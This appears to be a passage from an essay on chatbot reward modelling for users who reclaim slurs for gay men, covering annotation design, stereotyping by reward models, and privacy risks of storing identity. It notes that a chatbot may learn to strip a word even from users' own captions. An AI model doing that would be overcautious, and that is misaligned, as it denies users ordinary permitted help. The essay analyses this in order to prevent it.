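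An ordinary preference record doesn't show why an annotator rejected a reply. Suppose a gay annotator rejects one because the chatbot called him an f-word. The reward model may learn to penalize every use of the word, which could train the chatbot to remove it even from captions that users wrote themselves. The developer could prevent this by asking annotators separately whether the chatbot understood the user, whether it repeated the user's word appropriately, and whether it used the word in its own voice.

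### The costs of knowing who someone is

A chatbot that is told the user's community may treat the user as a typical member of it. In the caption example, the community annotators chose the cautious reply one time in ten. A reward model conditioned on their community would still score reply B higher for every gay user, and further training could make the chatbot give that reply almost every time. The majority's preference would then become the default within the community, even for gay men who hate the word.

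Conditioning can also introduce stereotypes. A user who mentions his husband while asking for tax advice probably doesn't want the chatbot to call him "diva". Elle's earlier paper, *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them towards a particular group's preferences wasn't enough to fix this.

Recording users' identities also creates privacy risks. A list of users' sexualities is as dangerous when held by a chatbot company as by a social media platform, and the chatbot company would store it alongside conversations about health, family and work. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' names with codes and checked the data for personal information, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Methods that infer preferences from past choices don't avoid these risks, because a list of numbers that predicts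 how a man feels about slurs for gay men may also reveal that he is gay, even if nobody has labelled it that way.

For most purposes, a chatbot can ask about a user's preference instead of their identity. A user could choose a setting such as "don't correct the words I use for myself and my friends". This would work for the man in the choir and for a straight woman whose gay friends accept her use of the word. A lesbian who dislikes all such words could leave it off. The setting might still hint at who someone is, so the company should let users delete it and shouldn't use it for anything else. Switching off corrections also shouldn't make the chatbot accept abusive requests, such as one to humiliate a neighbour.

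Many people never change their settings, so the company still has to choose a default. To choose it, the company needs preference data from annotators who have voluntarily stated their own community and who know the community of the user each reply is addressed to. It can collect this data from a few hundred paid, consenting people without recording the sexuality of everyone who uses the chatbot.
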